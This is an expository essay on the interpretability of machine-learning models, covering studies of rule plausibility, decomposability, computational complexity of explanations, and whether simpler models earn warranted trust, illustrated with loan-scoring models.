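A person can follow a rule perfectly and still think it is nonsense. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, give the example of a model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered ones. They call one model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, more *justifiable* if it conflicts less with what the user already knows, and more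 *plausible* if the user is more likely to accept it.

Researchers collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules, each with a short rule and a longer one, to test whether people find shorter rules more plausible. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The longer rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, exactly one ring, and brown spores. Participants said which rule seemed more plausible and how strongly they preferred it.

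The researchers measured the rank correlation between rule length and preference, where 0 means no link and positive values mean that people preferred longer rules. The correlation was 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for the quality of life in cities, and close to zero for traffic accidents and films. People showed no sign of favouring shorter rules in any of the four domains.

Some participants may have preferred longer rules because they misread "and". If a host invites "friends and colleagues", the guests don't all have to be both, and someone who reads a rule this way will think that each added condition brings in more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with screening questions that only people who read "and" in the logical sense could reliably pass. The preference for longer rules disappeared for rules about cities (−0.03) but remained for rules about mushrooms (0.28).

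Experts can also prefer longer explanations. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a model that showed the weight of every attribute for and against a diagnosis. In later work by Gamberger and Lavrač, medical experts found rules more plausible when the researchers added supporting facts that the rules didn't need. The preference may depend on prior knowledge. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare models. The students found larger models easier to understand for data about employment, which they were expected to know something about, but favoured smaller models for data about contact lenses.

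However, plausibility is a poor substitute for reliability. Fürnkranz and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which participants could not judge whether the rules were true, and in most pairs the two rules were about equally accurate on the data. The longer mushroom rules therefore gained acceptance without being more reliable. A developer who wanted users' trust to be warranted would have no reason to lengthen the rules.

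Understanding why a rule works is different from being able to apply it. "If it has a trunk, it's an elephant" is easy to apply, and most people would accept it. It works because other animals don't have trunks, but the rule contains no information about other animals. A longer description that included the tusks, grey skin and big ears would teach someone more about elephants but be slower to apply. Similarly, a loan officer can calculate Model B's score without knowing why late payments predict default. The experiments by Slack and Lage and their colleagues couldn't measure this sort of understanding, because the invented data and alien recipes had no underlying reasons for anyone to understand.

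### Ease of understanding at a fixed size

Studies from 2026 have found that models or solutions of the same size can differ in how easy people find them. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with a loan-default model that multiplies 42 features together, each raised to its own power. They cut it to seven features with almost no loss in predictive performance, then rewrote the equation as a sentence, a scorecard and a tally. The sentence lists which features point to default when they are high and which when they are low. The scorecard gives points for each condition, and the tally counts how many hold.

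Thirty-six people saw all four versions, along with four versions of a fraud model. For every version, 92% to 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. People rated all three rewritten versions as easier to understand than the equation, although the number of features was the same. For use in practice, respondents from finance and risk chose the sentence in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers chose the scorecard or the tally in 72%. Nobody saw the original 42-feature equation, so the study can't show whether cutting it to seven features helped anyone.

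It's odd that the sentence won, because nobody could use the version respondents saw to work out a prediction by hand. It gives no cutoff for "high" and no rule for a borrower who meets five of the seven conditions. The sample was small, and Lumadjeng and colleagues call the assessment exploratory, but it's another case in which the version that feels easy isn't the one people can apply by hand.

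Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Interpretability*, studied plans for packing items into bins, not predictive models. Their 73 participants compared pairs of equally good plans for the same items and bins, and said which was easier to understand. As the researchers had predicted when they preregistered the study, participants tended to choose plans that looked sorted, had simple contents in each bin, and followed the obvious strategy of packing the largest items first. But their measures of these properties explained only about 8% of the variation in choices. The choices were mostly consistent with one another, so people were probably also responding to properties that the measures missed.

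Size can also mislead when a model behaves more simply than its structure suggests. A tree might check income, credit history and late payments, yet nearly always give the same answer as a rule that checks only income. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents tried to recover hidden decision rules. Deeper trees were harder to recover on average, but a better predictor of difficulty than depth was how accurately the best single-field rule could imitate the hidden one. The experiment tested AI agents rather than people, but a person trying to learn a model from examples could presumably benefit from the same shortcut.

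### The sizes at which counting helps

For small models, the operation count is a reasonable guide to how long a loan officer will need to work through a decision on paper. The experiments covered decision sets of two to ten lines, and trees, regressions and networks of up to roughly 100 operations. Within that range, people generally took longer when there were more steps, so Model B should take longer than Model A. It doesn't follow that officers would make more mistakes with Model B or understand less about lending from it.

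Model C, at 2,500 operations, is far outside the range, and we can be confident that nobody will run it by hand. If the lender removed half of the trees, the count would fall to 1,250 and still nobody would run it by hand. Once a model is too big to follow, making it somewhat smaller improves its score but doesn't help anyone understand it.

A ceiling on the number of operations needed for one prediction, such as 100, would hardly limit the size of the whole model. By Slack and colleagues' counting rule, a decision tree of depth 32 takes 98 operations, so it would pass, but a balanced tree of that depth contains more than four billion questions.

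## Decomposability and model type

People may still be able to understand a large model one part at a time. Suppose a lender's model had 40 features, and each added or subtracted points regardless of the others. A loan officer could study the effect of income separately from the effect of late payments, without keeping the whole model in mind. Lipton called this property decomposability, and it has an exact mathematical version.

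### A prediction as a sum of parts

However complicated a model is, its prediction equals a sum of the following form, which Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, use to measure complexity:

prediction = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₁₃(x₁, x₃) + … + f₁₂…ₚ(x₁, x₂, …, xₚ)

The first term is a constant. The next terms are one function for each of the p features, then one for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on up to a function of all the features together. Functions of two or more features are *interactions*. A model needs them when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, for example if a high card balance counted against people only when they had also paid late.

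Model B's score has no interactions. Its constant is 50, and its single-feature functions are 2 × (years of credit history), 3 × (income in $10,000s) and so on. Most models are harder to break down this way. A model with ten features can have 10 single-feature functions, 45 two-feature functions and 120 three-feature functions, with 1,024 terms in total, and few people can picture a function of even three features. A practical measure therefore has to show how much of the model's behaviour the single-feature functions capture by themselves.

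The formula doesn't specify how to split up the prediction, so somebody has to decide that first. In *Functional Decomposition*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar gives the example of x₁ × x₂, where both features are positive. The product looks like a pure interaction, but raising x₁ always raises the prediction, so x₁ also seems to have an effect of its own. Without further rules, one could add the number of shoes somebody owns to the function for x₁ and subtract it again in the last term.

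Molnar and colleagues settle the matter with a method called *accumulated local effects*. To find the function for income, they take the people near each income level, work out how much their predictions would change if income moved slightly and nothing else did, and average the changes. Adding up these averages from the lowest income to the highest gives a curve, which they shift so that its average is zero. They do the same for every feature, add the curves to the average prediction, and see how far the total is from what the model really predicts:

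interaction strength = sum of (prediction − f₀ − single-feature functions)² ÷ sum of (prediction − f₀)²

The share of variation that the single-feature functions account for is 1 minus this number. If the share is 1, their curves describe the model completely.

For example, a rule might flag applicants who have both a late payment and a high card balance, with an output of 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants have each feature, independently of the other, so the average output is 0.25. Each feature's function adds 0.25 if the feature is present and subtracts 0.25 if it is absent. Adding both functions to the average gives −0.25 for people with neither feature, 0.25 for people with one, and 0.75 for people with both. The real outputs are 0, 0 and 1, so the sum is off by 0.25 every time. The interaction strength is one third and the single-feature share is 67%. If the rule instead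 flagged people with exactly one of the two features, anybody could still remember and apply it, but the single-feature share would drop to zero because neither feature makes any difference on average.

Trained models show the same problem. Molnar and colleagues measured several on data about superconductors:

| Model | Features used | Interaction strength |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 81 | 0.00 |
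| Decision tree of depth 2 | 3 | 0.22 |
| Random forest | 81 | 0.25 |

A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees. By this measure, a tree that anyone can follow in two steps scores nearly as badly as the forest, while an equation with 81 terms gets a perfect score. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores a model's structure and can be large for short trees. The measure fails the validity test as a way of ranking different kinds of models by how well people understand them.

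The measure is more useful for deciding how far to trust a set of curves. Molnar and colleagues also trained models to predict the quality of white wines, on a scale from 0 to 10, from 11 chemical properties. The most accurate model was off by 0.41 points on average and had an interaction strength of 0.64, so its 11 single-feature curves together accounted for only 36% of the variation in its predictions. A random forest trained on bicycle rental data had an interaction strength of 0.06. Its single-feature curves gave a fairly complete picture of the model, even though random forests are usually called black boxes.

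### Generalized additive models

A developer can also build a model that has no interactions in the first place. A *generalized additive model* stops after the single-feature functions:

prediction = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Linear regression is the special case of a generalized additive model in which every function is a straight line. In Model B, the twentieth year of credit history is worth two points, just like the first. A generalized additive model with curved functions could give five points for each of the first three years and almost nothing after the tenth, and a loan officer could see this on a graph. Some versions add a few interactions between pairs of features, which people can still view as coloured maps. The best-known example is Caruana and colleagues' model of deaths from pneumonia.

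Molnar's chapter recommends such models when most interactions are zero, and especially when no interaction involves three or more features. But the single-feature share doesn't depend on the shape of the curves, and a curve with many bends is harder to remember than a straight line, so Molnar and colleagues also count the straight segments needed to approximate each curve. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023), which scores models on similar counts, warns that a model with low values on all of them can still be complex.

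Even with Model B, the sum describes the score, not the decision. Another $10,000 of income adds three points to any applicant's score, but it changes the decision only for those who have at least 47 but fewer than 50 points. So whether income affects the decision for a particular applicant depends on her other three features.

### When the parts mislead

Suppose that a lender's score is 10x − 9z, where x is the applicant's income according to her tax return and z is her income according to her bank, both in $10,000s. The two incomes are nearly always almost equal, so people with higher bank incomes usually get higher scores. Someone with $40,000 on both records scores 40 − 36 = 4, and someone with $80,000 on both scores 80 − 72 = 8. The score has only two weights and no interactions, but a loan officer who looked at the −9 would wrongly conclude that the model penalises people whose bank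 records show a high income.

Each weight correctly gives the change in score when one income figure changes and the other stays fixed. For example, if only the bank's figure were $10,000 too high, correcting it would raise the score by nine points. But the weights are misleading about how the model treats real applicants, because applicants who differ in one figure usually differ in the other too. Writing the score as x + 9(x − z), the applicant's income plus nine times the gap between the two records, shows this treatment more clearly. Both forms make identical predictions and have zero interaction strength, so this measure doesn't distinguish the helpful form from the misleading one.

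The training data may not even determine such weights. If the two incomes never differ by more than $100, then x and z differ by at most 0.01, so 10x − 9z differs from x by at most 0.09. The lender could use x alone, z alone or 10x − 9z and get almost the same predictions, so a slightly different batch of past borrowers could produce very different weights.

Unreadable features cause a simpler problem. A score of 50 + 3 × (component 7) − 2 × (component 12) is a perfectly additive model, and it is useless to a loan officer who doesn't know what the components are. Lipton's definition requires both the inputs and the arithmetic to be intelligible, but the single-feature share covers only the arithmetic. He also observed that linear models often need heavily engineered features to be as accurate as deep neural networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. A linear model can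 therefore have less readable inputs than a neural network, despite its simpler equation. In his own work on clinical records, linear models could approach a neural network's accuracy only by giving up decomposability.

A feature's weight also depends on which other features the developer includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity. In an invented population of 100 old and 100 young people, 16 of the 80 vaccinated old people catch flu (20%), compared with 6 of the 20 unvaccinated (30%). Among the young, 1 of the 20 vaccinated people catches flu (5%), compared with 8 of the 80 unvaccinated (10%). Vaccinated people catch flu less often in both groups. But if the model leaves out age, vaccination gets a positive weight, because 17 of the 100 vaccinated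 people catch flu, compared with 14 of the 100 unvaccinated.

Changing a feature's units can also make its weight misleading. If the lender recorded income in dollars, Model B's weight on income would fall from 3 to 0.0003. Nobody's score would change, but a reader who judged importance by the size of the weights would conclude that income hardly matters.

### Model type and the difficulty of answering questions

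Many people go by the model's type instead of measuring decomposability. According to Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) in *It's Just Not That Simple*, practitioners generally accept rules, decision trees and linear models as interpretable and treat neural networks and random forests as black boxes. Lipton rejected the idea that any type is interpretable in itself, because a compact neural network can be easier to take in than a deep tree or a linear model with a great many features.

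The best defence of the label comes from the theory of computational complexity, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, propose that one type of model is more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its predictions more easily. They consider models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, and three main questions:

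- **Smallest change:** what is the smallest number of features that would have to change to flip the output?
- **Smallest sufficient set:** what is the smallest set of the applicant's features that guarantees the same output, whatever the others are?
- **Counting completions:** if some features are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval?

A small points system illustrates these. It gives three points for a long credit history, two for a steady income and two for having no late payments, and it approves anyone with at least four. An applicant with a long history, no steady income and a late payment has three points, so the system refuses her. The smallest change that would get her approved is to one feature, since a steady income would bring her to five points. The smallest sufficient set for her refusal contains two features, her lack of a steady income and her late payment,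 because nobody with both can get more than three points. If we fix only her long history, three of the four combinations of the other features lead to approval.

Barceló and colleagues proved how hard each question is in general:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | fast | fast | hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest sufficient set | hard (NP-complete) | fast | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
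| Counting completions | fast | hard (#P-complete) | hard (#P-complete) |

"Fast" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. For problems in the other cells, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. For a linear model, a computer can find the smallest change by ranking the features by how far each would move the score towards the threshold, then changing the highest-ranked ones first. This doesn't work for a neural network, which can represent any logical formula, so questions about the network can be as hard as questions about any such formula.

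Trees are easier than neural networks on all three questions. Linear models are easier than neural networks on the first two. Exact counting is hard for both, but fast methods can approximate the count for linear models, while under standard assumptions no fast method can do so for neural networks. Barceló and colleagues also found that, if a standard conjecture is true, the smallest change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6 when the weights have limited precision. These results agree with the usual ranking. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall, since each is easier than the other on one of the questions.

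Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, later compared questions about one prediction with questions about the whole model, and found that the two often differ in difficulty even for the same type of model. Linear models illustrate why. Suppose a linear model gives six points, six points and one point for three features, and approves applicants who score at least six. Despite its weight, the third feature can never change a decision. That is easy to see here, but with many features and large weights, checking whether a feature ever matters means searching for a combination of the others that lands just below the threshold, which is an NP-complete problem. A computer can quickly check a decision tree by fixing the feature at "yes" in one copy and "no" in another, then looking for an applicant on whom the copies disagree.

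Complexity theorists have since studied more types of model, including generalized additive models in *Additive Models Explained* (2025). If every feature is yes-or-no, each feature's curve has only two points, so a straight line fits it exactly. The additive model is then a linear model, and counting completions is as hard as before.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines when explanations can be computed efficiently for ensembles, which are models like Model C that combine many smaller ones. Ensembles can be hard to explain even if every tree in them is tiny. For example, a logical puzzle made of clauses such as "A or B or not C" can be turned into an ensemble. Each clause becomes a tree of at most three questions that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise, and the model approves an applicant if the outputs add up to the number of clauses. An applicant is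 then approved only if her features solve the puzzle, so finding out whether *anyone* could be approved is as hard as solving such puzzles, which is NP-complete. Finding the smallest change that would get an applicant approved is at least as hard, so a sum of small trees can be as difficult as a neural network on this question.

Barceló and colleagues point out that the results also depend on which questions people ask. *ExplAIner* (2026) provides a query language for explanations, so users are not limited to a fixed list of questions.

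### Easy for a computer, hard for a person

Complexity theory describes how the work grows for the worst models of a type, but a lender needs to analyze only one particular model. Although Model C belongs to a hard type, it has only four features and 7,500 questions. Its output can change only when a feature crosses one of the thresholds in those questions, so a computer can quickly find out whether changing a single feature would get the applicant approved by trying at most 7,500 altered records. A neural network with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all.

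A model of an easy type can also be hard for a person to interpret. In a linear model with 5,000 features, a computer can sort the weights and almost instantly find the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision, but no loan officer could find it by looking at the weights. "Fast" only means that the computing time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the model, so a fast task can still take a person too long.

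Getting an answer is also different from understanding the model. If a computer reports that a steady income would have been enough, the applicant learns one fact about one decision, and she would learn the same fact if the model were a neural network. Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a study of how a formal notion of interpretability matches common beliefs about a subjective one, and they don't claim that their notion is definitive. It gives the word "interpretable" a precise meaning, but experiments would have to test whether people understand some types of model better than others.

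### Rankings of model types and evidence from users

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, popularised a chart that plots types of model by performance and explainability. Neural networks are at one end, with high performance and low explainability, and decision trees are at the other. Researchers have drawn many similar charts. In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) combined these charts into one ranking, from least to most explainable: deep neural networks, ensembles, support vector machines, decision trees, linear regression. (A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible.) They found that the charts rested on their creators' judgement and that nobody had tested them on users.

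Herm and colleagues trained all five types to detect heart disease from 13 facts about a patient, using 303 cases, and to detect brain tumours, using 3,762 scans. They then showed predictions to medical students recruited online, 100 for the heart task and 101 for the brain task. Each type came with whatever picture it naturally provides, such as a tree diagram, and the students rated how good an explanation it was on a seven-point scale. The students were not told how accurate the models were.

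| Model type | Accuracy, heart disease | Accuracy, brain tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 44% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 58% |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 66% |
| Random forest | 78% | 66% |
| Deep neural network | 84% | 89% |

On both tasks, the students rated decision trees and random forests about equally. They rated linear regression and support vector machines lower, and also about equally. According to the combined ranking, linear regression should have come first and random forests second to last. Only the neural network's position matched the charts, with clearly lower ratings than the rest on the brain scans. An earlier study using four datasets, by Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021), also found that the trade-off between performance and explainability was much less gradual than people assume and varied with the situation.

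However, the students' ratings are weak evidence about understanding. Each forest contained 100 trees, more than anyone could have worked through. The most likely reason for the tie, as Herm and colleagues suggest, is that both types came with a picture of a tree. The neural network came with no explanation, so the design almost guaranteed it a low rating. In a second experiment, 98 participants saw the network's brain-scan predictions with various post-hoc explanations, and every kind got better ratings than no explanation, although the model type was the same. High ratings also didn't indicate a good model. The students valued the decision tree's explanations even though the tree was barely more accurate on the brain scans than a program that always answered "no tumour", which would have been right 55% of the time.

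Bell and colleagues tested understanding more directly. They used two real policy problems, which were identifying Portuguese students at risk of failing and estimating house prices in King County, Washington, so that tax inspectors know which homes to visit first. They trained two types of interpretable model and two types of black-box model. In one task, participants saw the profile of a student or house and predicted how the model would classify it. In the other, they saw the profile and the model's output, and picked the feature that contributed most. Each comparison between black-box and interpretable models had 160 observations for each category.

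Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. If anything, people did best with the black boxes on both tasks and both problems, with or without explanations from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the features. More information helped only when it didn't confuse people.

An especially common mistake among participants who saw a tree diagram was to choose the feature at the top as the most important, whether or not it was, despite detailed instructions. The first question in a tree may not affect the output at all. For example, a tree might start by asking about credit history and then, on both branches, refuse anyone with a late payment and approve everybody else. Following the route through a tree reveals a set of conditions that guarantees the output, but some of them may be unnecessary. Finding the smallest such set is the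 one question that Barceló and colleagues proved to be hard for trees.

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the model types are equally easy to understand. Participants may also have predicted outputs from common sense, since most people can guess which students are likely to fail without knowing anything about the model. Slack and colleagues ruled this out by leaving the features unnamed, and their participants did better with trees than with regressions or neural networks. But those participants were calculating by hand. A loan officer rarely does that, and she knows a lot about borrowers, so Bell and colleagues' tasks are closer to her situation. A label such as "decision tree" or "neural network" is a poor guide to how well she will anticipate the model.

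## Whether simpler models earn trust

Being able to anticipate what Model B will do doesn't guarantee that a loan officer will trust it, or that she should. "Trust" can mean her attitude to the model, her behaviour when she uses it, or a fit between either of these and the model's reliability.

A user's attitude towards a model is how far she believes it will do what she needs. Researchers usually measure this by asking her, for instance for a rating from 1 to 9. Her behaviour is what she does when a prediction conflicts with her own judgement. She might say she distrusts the model but follow it anyway because she is busy. Her trust is warranted only if it results from the model's reliability and matches it.

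It also matters what she trusts the model to do. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) borrows the idea of *contractual trust* from Jacovi and colleagues (2021), meaning trust that a model will do some specified thing. The officer could reasonably trust Model C more than Model A to predict repayment, since it is more accurate, but trust Model A more never to hold a late payment against anybody, since it looks only at credit history. A single rating of "trust in the model" mixes these two kinds of trust.

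### Weight of advice

A common measure of behaviour is *weight of advice*, which is how far people move towards a prediction after they see it:

weight of advice = (initial estimate − final estimate) ÷ (initial estimate − model's prediction)

If the officer thinks an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying, the model predicts 80%, and she changes her estimate to 60%, the weight of advice is (40 − 60) ÷ (40 − 80) = 0.5, because she moved halfway to the model's prediction. The weight is 0 if she ignores the model, 1 if she adopts its prediction, negative if she moves away from the prediction, and above 1 if she overshoots it.

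The formula leaves out what happened to the loan. If the applicant repays, the officer's error has fallen from 60 points to 40, but if the applicant defaults, it has risen from 40 to 60. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases, so a higher weight is an improvement only if the model's predictions are better than the officer's. If a fault made Model C approve applicants at random, an explanation that persuaded officers to follow the model more often would do harm.

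Too little trust in a machine can be just as dangerous as too much, and Shen mentions an accident of each kind from the research on automation. The pilots of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed, and the plane crashed. The captain of the cruise ship Costa Concordia left the computer's route and hit a reef, which more trust in the machine would have helped him avoid.

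### Better understanding without more trust

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, measured understanding and trust separately. They showed 199 people a linear model that used 15 attributes to sort graduate school applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. Some participants saw a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, while others saw only the attributes and the decision. In both conditions, some participants could also change an applicant's attributes and see how the decision changed. A control group saw only a list of the attributes. All participants then answered 12 questions about the model's behaviour and rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

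The control group averaged 4.6 correct answers. People who could experiment with the model and see its workings got 2.9 more right, and those who could experiment without seeing the workings got 2.3 more. Yet average trust in every group was within a quarter of a point of the control group's 4.5, and none of the differences in trust was statistically significant. With only about 40 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a half-point increase in trust.

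This is not necessarily a failure, because all the groups judged the same model, and the control group's trust may already have been about right. The participants' comments suggest why understanding didn't increase trust. Some were uneasy about a machine making the final decision at all. Others thought it would miss exceptions, or wanted to argue their case to a person. Learning how a weighted sum works can't answer these objections, and might strengthen the one about exceptions.

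The researchers had hidden the names of a few attributes so that participants couldn't answer questions about them from common sense, and this made some people distrust the model. One participant complained that these mystery attributes had a lot of weight. Every group saw the unnamed attributes, but the control group couldn't find out how much they mattered. Better understanding may therefore have lowered some people's trust while raising other people's, and those who trusted the model less for this reason had good grounds.

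### Explanations and outcomes

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, compared two ways of earning trust in a model, explaining its predictions and showing people how they turned out. In two online experiments, with 800 and 711 people, participants estimated the chances that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They saw each couple's ages and races, their ratings of each other, and how similar their interests were. After making estimates for ten couples, they saw a model's prediction for each couple and could revise their estimates.

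During this second round, some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature affected the model's predictions, either overall (calculated with SHAP) or for the couple in question (calculated with LIME). Some participants learned the actual outcome after each couple. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the effects on weight of advice, in standard deviations.

| What participants saw | First experiment | Second experiment |
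|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | 0.16 to 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Features important overall | 0.01 to 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.26 |
| Features important for the couple | −0.004 to 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.30 |

Outcomes raised reliance in both experiments, but only one of the four intervals for explanations excludes zero. Weight of advice means little when a person's first estimate is already close to the prediction, so the researchers dropped cases with a gap of less than 15 percentage points. That cutoff was arbitrary, and the effect of explanations did not hold up under others. Still, all four intervals lie mostly above zero, so a small effect, perhaps a third to a half as large as that of outcomes, fits the results better than no effect.

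The model was more accurate than the participants on average, so people were generally right to rely on it more, though that doesn't settle whether they made better predictions. In an exploratory analysis, Ahn and colleagues found that people who saw outcomes relied on the model less right after a case where following it had made their estimate worse. Their trust responded to the model's performance, as warranted trust should, but one bad prediction is very little evidence of the model's accuracy.

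A loan officer learns little about a model's accuracy from watching ten predictions. Model C is five points more accurate than Model A, but if one officer watches Model A make ten predictions and another watches Model C make ten for different applicants, the officer with Model A will see at least as many correct predictions about half the time. Loan officers may also wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that feedback is not always available in time. Officers would learn far more from a summary of the model's errors on thousands of past loans than from watching a few cases.

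These experiments added post-hoc explanations to the same predictions, so they are not evidence about replacing a model with a simpler one. Cheng and colleagues also kept the model fixed.

### Accuracy that people can see

Papenmeier (2019), in *Trust in automated decision making*, varied both the model's accuracy and its explanations. The 327 participants acted as a social media administrator and judged whether 15 tweets were offensive. They then judged the same tweets again with the help of a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The least accurate classifier was trained on reversed labels. The classifier came with truthful explanations that highlighted words behind its classification, nonsensical ones that highlighted words at random, or no explanations.

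Accuracy affected trust the most. People did not trust the classifier with 3% accuracy even when its explanations were truthful, and there was no evidence that adding an explanation increased trust. But a bad explanation could reduce it. With the 76% classifier, people who saw random highlights reported less trust than those who saw truthful ones.

Participants could judge the classifier's accuracy for themselves because most people can recognise an offensive tweet. A loan officer can't tell from an application whether the model's prediction is wrong. So accuracy may not affect trust as strongly in lending, unless the officer sees evidence of it.

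People's reported trust also differed from their behaviour. They reported the most trust in the 97% classifier when it had no explanations, but they were more willing to follow it when it had truthful ones. Papenmeier's measure of behaviour was how often people changed their answers to agree with the classifier when it was wrong, as a share of their opportunities to do so, so a higher score means more misplaced reliance. The measure is also noisy for the best classifier, which gave each participant at most one such opportunity, compared with as many as 14 for the worst.

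### Looking too simple

People may also take simplicity as a sign that a model is crude. In *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) told 57 psychology students at Cardiff University that an AI could predict a wine's region almost perfectly from seven measurements. The students learned the same task, and 44 of them had help from a *surrogate tree*, a decision tree that imitates a more complicated model. The tree had a depth of one, two or three.

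Students who saw deeper trees trusted the AI more. But the 13 students who saw no tree generally trusted it more than those who saw a tree of depth one or two. The simplest explanations may therefore have reduced trust, although 13 people are too few to be confident about this.

All three trees helped students classify the wines about equally well, so usefulness doesn't explain why the deeper tree earned more trust. Students took roughly three times as long to use it as the tree of depth one, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that some may have justified this effort by deciding that the system must be trustworthy. Students may instead have responded to how well the tree matched the AI, since a deeper tree can imitate it more closely. The experiment changed depth and closeness together, so it can't separate their effects.

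Students with deeper trees also said that they understood the AI better. If smaller trees were always more interpretable, these students should have reported understanding it less. The tree of depth one was easy to follow, but it contained only a single question and left out most of what the AI did, so a student could understand the tree perfectly and still know little about the AI.

*Good Explanation for Algorithmic Transparency* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes the larger experiment behind Fazelpour's example of people losing trust when they saw a simple decision tree. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *New Framework Helps Consumers Understand Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), the researchers asked 1,205 American adults to imagine applying for a car loan from a bank that used an algorithm, then told each of them, at random, that the algorithm had approved or rejected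 the application. Among the approved applicants, those who saw a decision tree rated the explanation less favourably than those who got no explanation. The researchers suggested that the tree looked too simple to people who expected something more sophisticated.

Lu and colleagues list trust among the perceptions they measured, but the ratings in the university's summary concern understanding, intuitiveness, fairness and satisfaction. The claim that people lost trust is therefore Fazelpour's description of the result. The summary also limits the finding to approved applicants. They gave more favourable ratings than rejected applicants whatever explanation they saw, even though the researchers had assigned the decisions at random, so approval was no evidence of the algorithm's quality.

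A customer who distrusted the lender's Model A because it looked crude would be right only by luck. She would distrust an equally simple model just as much even if it were as accurate as Model C, so her distrust would not depend on reliability.

### Running a model and reading it

Shen argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will is both. The argument is about what people need to judge whether a model deserves trust, not what makes them feel trust. A person who can run a model at will can choose any inputs, whereas Ahn and colleagues' participants saw the outcomes of ten couples that somebody else had chosen.

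One argument holds that people don't need to see inside a model to trust it. To trust a model is to expect it to behave in a certain way, and anyone who can run it on any data can collect evidence of how it behaves. Seeing inside the model might provide further evidence. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually learn to trust the device.

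This argument doesn't justify its step from predictions to outcomes. The lender could run Model C on a million invented applicants and learn exactly whom the model would approve, but not who would repay. To learn that, it needs real records with known outcomes, from the kind of people who will apply in future. A good record with past borrowers may not carry over to new ones. Developers of early medical models wrongly concluded that a model tested at one hospital would work at another. Shen accepts that people often lack the right data and have to infer from whatever they have.

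Reading the model can help here. If all wages and prices rise by 50%, an applicant who used to earn $40,000 now earns $60,000, so Model B gives her six more points, though she can buy no more than before. Someone reading the formula could foresee this before inflation affected any applications. A tester could discover a similar problem in Model C by running it on altered records, but she would have to think of inflation first. Shen grants that people who understand a model can come up with revealing inputs without collecting data. Interpretability may not be strictly necessary for judging a model, but it can sometimes take less effort than testing, and effort is part of the necessity test.

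Shen compares models to software to argue that interpretability is not sufficient. Programmers may trust a short program after reading it, but they test long ones. This argument fits small models less well, because anyone who can read Model B can also calculate its predictions by hand. The conclusion still holds for accuracy, since Model B's formula doesn't show that it is right 81% of the time, and a formula with random weights would be just as easy to read.

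The weakest part of Shen's paper is the claim that running a model is necessary. Model B can never penalise an applicant for having a higher income, because the weight on income is positive. A reader can see this without running the model, whereas no number of ordinary trial runs on a black box would prove it. Shen concedes that knowledge of a model's internals can be enough when the model and the contract are both simple. So running the model is necessary for many real applications, but not in general, contrary to the paper's subtitle.

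Shen also thinks that interpretability is better at giving people reasons to distrust a model than to trust it. Researchers found that an image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so they could expect it to fail on pictures of sauce without a spoon. Finding dozens of sensible-looking features would not establish that a classifier works. But people who can see inside a model don't always become more critical of it. Shen cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) in which people were less able to correct the mistakes of interpretable models.

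Shen recommends making the evidence about a model's behaviour understandable, whether or not the model is. For the lender, this could mean telling loan officers in plain words how often Model C has been wrong about applicants with short credit histories. The officers could use this information without reading the model's trees, though they would have to trust whoever compiled it.

A refused applicant may be less willing to do that, because the lender has an interest in defending its model. If the lender publishes Model B, she can run it herself on any record. She could do the same with Model C if the lender published its 500 trees, but she would need a computer and the skill to run the trees on it.

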